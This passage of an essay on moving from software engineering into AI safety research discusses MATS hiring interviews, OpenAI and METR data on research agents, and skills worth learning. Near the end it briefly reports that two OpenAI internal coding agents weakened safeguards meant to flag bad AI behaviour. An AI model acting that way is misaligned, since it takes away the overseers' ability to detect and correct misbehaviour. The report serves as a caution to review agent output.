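Interviewees found research taste, which DeepMind's work on autoencoders illustrated, the hardest skill to find. They also wanted more machine learning training of the kind bootcamps give. But several of the other gaps they named are in software skills: finding one's way around a large codebase, learning existing infrastructure quickly, coordinating with other teams, and writing code to suit how long people will use it. An evaluation that a company will run for two years needs more careful code than a script that answers one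 question this afternoon. An experienced engineer probably has most of these skills already, though she may need practice at writing rough code when it will only be used briefly.

Frontier companies, which build the most capable models, also separate safety research from implementation. A researcher might show that some extra training makes a model refuse dangerous requests more often. An implementation engineer then has to add that training to the product without making the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. This work takes senior software skill, usually built over years in industry, and companies often give it to their own engineers, who already know the systems.

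This suggests that an experienced engineer could take an ordinary engineering job at such a company and move across later. MATS gives no figures on how often people manage this. Some people in the field would also object to the first job, because it may speed up the development of the systems that worry them.

### What interviews can show

One person conducted all 23 interviews, analysed them and wrote the report, which MATS calls a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Interviews like these are good evidence of what managers think they want and why, but poor evidence of how common a view is. For example, MATS reports that a majority of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. If that meant 15 of 23, or 65%, the 95% margin of error would be about ±20 points. Even that assumes a random sample, whereas MATS chose the organisations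 from its own knowledge of the field.

It also stands to benefit from one of its conclusions, that fellowships like its own are crucial to hiring. The conclusion is probably true anyway, because employers rely heavily on having seen someone work. But the interviewees also said that three-month fellowship projects were often too short to show who could work independently. Some still suggested four-week trials, in which they would learn less about each candidate but could screen four or five times as many.

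Someone replying to a reader's question said that MATS had not formally checked how well the 2024 study had held up. Their impression was that companies still wanted Iterators but expected AI to replace much of what Iterators do within a few years, and so were looking for those with exceptional taste.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* measured how far this replacement had gone. It reported that the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Agents had also taken over much of the help that colleagues used to give each other. Posts in one of the main technical support channels had declined, fewer people came to troubleshooting sessions, and one team had stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and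 people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often agents completed delegated research tasks with no human intervention.

| Time the task would take a person | March | October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models.

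According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. That could matter a lot. Suppose agents complete 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and never improve. If 26% of the delegated tasks are easy, the overall rate is

0.26 × 60% + 0.74 × 10% = 23%

If 72% of the tasks are easy, the figure is 46%, so a change in the mix of tasks could produce the whole rise in the first row. The bias seems more likely to go the other way here. In September OpenAI said its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work than before. If the tasks within each band also became harder, the table understates how much the agents improved.

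OpenAI's method of identifying successes is also a problem. For the September figures, an automated classifier judged each task, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. A classifier may mistake an experiment with a silent error for a success, as people do. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison, but detecting such errors will be somewhat difficult for any automated method.

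Agents do much better at monitoring training runs than at serving code. Monitoring mostly means reading logs and comparing numbers with what they should be. Serving code has to be fast, work under heavy load and fit into a large existing system, and mistakes in it can easily change a model's answers, as the bugs in vLLM showed. Serving is close to what infrastructure engineers have always done, so for now this looks like good news for them. But the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so it would be unwise to plan a career around it. Researchers may also be keeping the simple serving tasks for themselves, which would make the agents look worse than they are.

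### Coding and judgement in METR's tests

OpenAI's figures come from the work its researchers happened to delegate, whereas METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives models a fixed set of tasks and measures each task's difficulty by how long it would take a skilled person. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of tasks that models complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of mostly software tasks. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

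Models did worse on tasks whose success is harder to check. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a program can check whether code passes its tests much more easily than whether a research direction is worth pursuing.

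The first result matters most for engineers, because both of the engineers who wrote about retraining did best in evaluation work. An agent can build the containers, write the scorer and handle the retries, but on this evidence it can't yet be relied on to decide what is worth measuring. "None useful" is hard to interpret, though, without knowing how strict the judges were. METR's staff design evaluations for a living and would presumably reject many suggestions from people too. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

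METR has also estimated how much AI is speeding up research as a whole. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

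The argument that followed bears on which skills will be scarce. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that AI must be speeding up researchers' own work by much more than two times, perhaps ten, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments. (She works at METR but not on this assessment.) Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that Anthropic had good reason to expand its computing power at the same time. Allowing for this, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, where METR had put it at 80%. He uses a model in which

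progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If agents multiply labour by ten and computing power stays the same, progress rises by a factor of 10^0.55, or about 3.5. Each unit of labour then has only a tenth as much computing power, so if agents propose and write ten times as many experiments of the same size, nine out of ten will have to wait and someone has to choose which one runs. The exponents are guesses, but any model in which experiments need scarce computing power has the same consequence.

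### Whether agents narrow the gap or widen it

Agents could narrow the gap by supplying machine learning knowledge on request. An engineer who doesn't know that LayerNorm weights are copies can ask an agent and get an answer in seconds. She can also ask many basic questions without embarrassment. That might have helped Brockman, who was too timid to change his colleagues' models. The drop in support requests at OpenAI suggests that researchers already use agents this way.

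This could ease the shortage of supervisors. If an agent could answer three of the five hours of questions a newcomer has each week, the senior researcher with ten hours to spare could take on five newcomers instead of two. But the remaining questions would mostly be about judgement, and the people MATS Research interviewed didn't describe supervision getting easier. They thought automation was raising the standard newcomers have to meet.

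Their reason was that senior engineers get much more out of agents than junior ones. A senior engineer recognises badly designed code and tells the agent what to fix. Junior engineers often accept what the agent writes and end up with "spaghetti code" that someone later has to rewrite. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years.

The size of this effect depends on how good the agents are and how much code they write. Suppose a senior engineer catches 80% of an agent's faulty code and a junior catches 20%.

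| The agent writes | Faulty pieces the senior accepts | Faulty pieces the junior accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 pieces, 30 of them faulty | 6 | 24 |
| 100 pieces, 10 of them faulty | 2 | 8 |
| 300 pieces, 30 of them faulty | 6 | 24 |

Better agents reduce the damage in the second row, but in the third row each engineer uses them to produce three times as much work, and the damage returns to its first-row level. The junior also looks more productive. In the first row he accepts 94 pieces and the senior accepts 76, so a manager who counts finished work would prefer the junior until someone found the faults.

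The interviews took place about a year before METR's measurements. At a doubling every 3.6 months, the length of task that models can handle grows about tenfold a year, so the interviewees were describing much weaker agents. Today's agents write better code and can review each other's. The difference between senior and junior engineers, which none of the interviewees measured, may have shrunk since then.

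A software engineer who moves into research may have ten years' experience of writing code and none of running experiments. If an agent gives her a finished comparison between a new training method and a baseline, she will probably notice a duplicated function or a missing check. But she may not notice that the agent tried eight prompts for the new method and one for the baseline, or that it dropped the tasks that timed out. The code could be tidy and correct despite either flaw.

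An agent may well point out such a flaw if she asks it to look for one. It is harder when she has no reason to ask, or when the agent correctly lists twenty possible flaws and she has to decide which could change the result. The Decoder describes scientists who ran into the same limit when they used agents to modernise research software. The agents wrote some calculations that used more computing power than necessary and scaled a correction factor wrongly, and plausible test results weren't enough to show that the code was right. People set the goals, the criteria for success and the methods of checking, and the agents wrote the code. One of these projects moved the immunology program MHCflurry to PyTorch, after an attempt in early 2025 failed, which its developer blames on the models of the time.

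In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI, as EconoTimes also reports. A reviewer who checks only whether the requested feature works would miss a change like that, which is another reason to read what agents produce.

Agents seem to have narrowed the gap in knowledge a good deal and the gap in judgement much less. They have also taken over much of the work that needs only knowledge, so more of the remaining work depends on judgement. These changes probably help an experienced engineer who wants an implementation role, since she already has the software judgement and can ask agents for the knowledge she lacks. Someone who wants to design experiments will find it easier to start than Rahtz did, but perhaps no easier to get hired.

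### What is worth learning now

Speed at writing standard code has lost most of its value. In 2024 MATS suggested that, of two people with the same score on a coding test, the faster was the better Iterator, but AI agents are now faster than both. Memorising a library's functions and being able to write PPO without looking anything up have also lost most of their value.

Engineers still need to learn the basics. Someone who has never trained a network won't find it suspicious that a classifier with ten classes starts at a loss of 4.6. Building a small transformer by hand is worth the week or two it takes, because the engineer learns what the numbers should look like, but building a second or third is probably not worth the time.

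Writing the checks before the code has become more valuable, and software engineers are already good at it. One researcher in The Decoder's article wanted an agent to speed up hifiasm, a program that assembles genomes from fragments. Before asking for any changes, he built a test setup with separate training and validation datasets, so that an improvement on the first would have to hold up on the second. Engineers who have written acceptance tests for a contractor have done something similar. They may still need to learn the statistics and the habit of asking what else could explain a good result.

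Agents also make some of this easier to practise. A learner can have one plant ten faults in a working experiment, some in the code and some in the design, and then try to find them without help. She can check her answers within minutes, whereas she might never learn what was wrong with a real experiment. She can also write down the result she expects before reading an agent's analysis, as Nanda recommends doing with a mentor. These exercises will train her to recognise known kinds of mistake, but may help her less with choosing a research question.

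It is harder to practise directing agents on the scale that OpenAI's researchers do. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, nearly three times what Rahtz spent on computing in eight months. That researcher would rather have lost 40% of the team's staff than the agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests how unfamiliar the job may be to someone who has studied alone with one agent at a time.

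An agent also can't supply the reference that employers trust most. To earn it, an engineer has to do work that an experienced researcher sees. MATS's interviewees suggested giving fellows access to large shared codebases, where they could submit pull requests and deal with other people's infrastructure. Outside a fellowship, the closest equivalent is probably contributing to an open safety tool such as Inspect, as BlueDot advises, for long enough that the maintainers learn how the engineer responds when they find a problem in her work.
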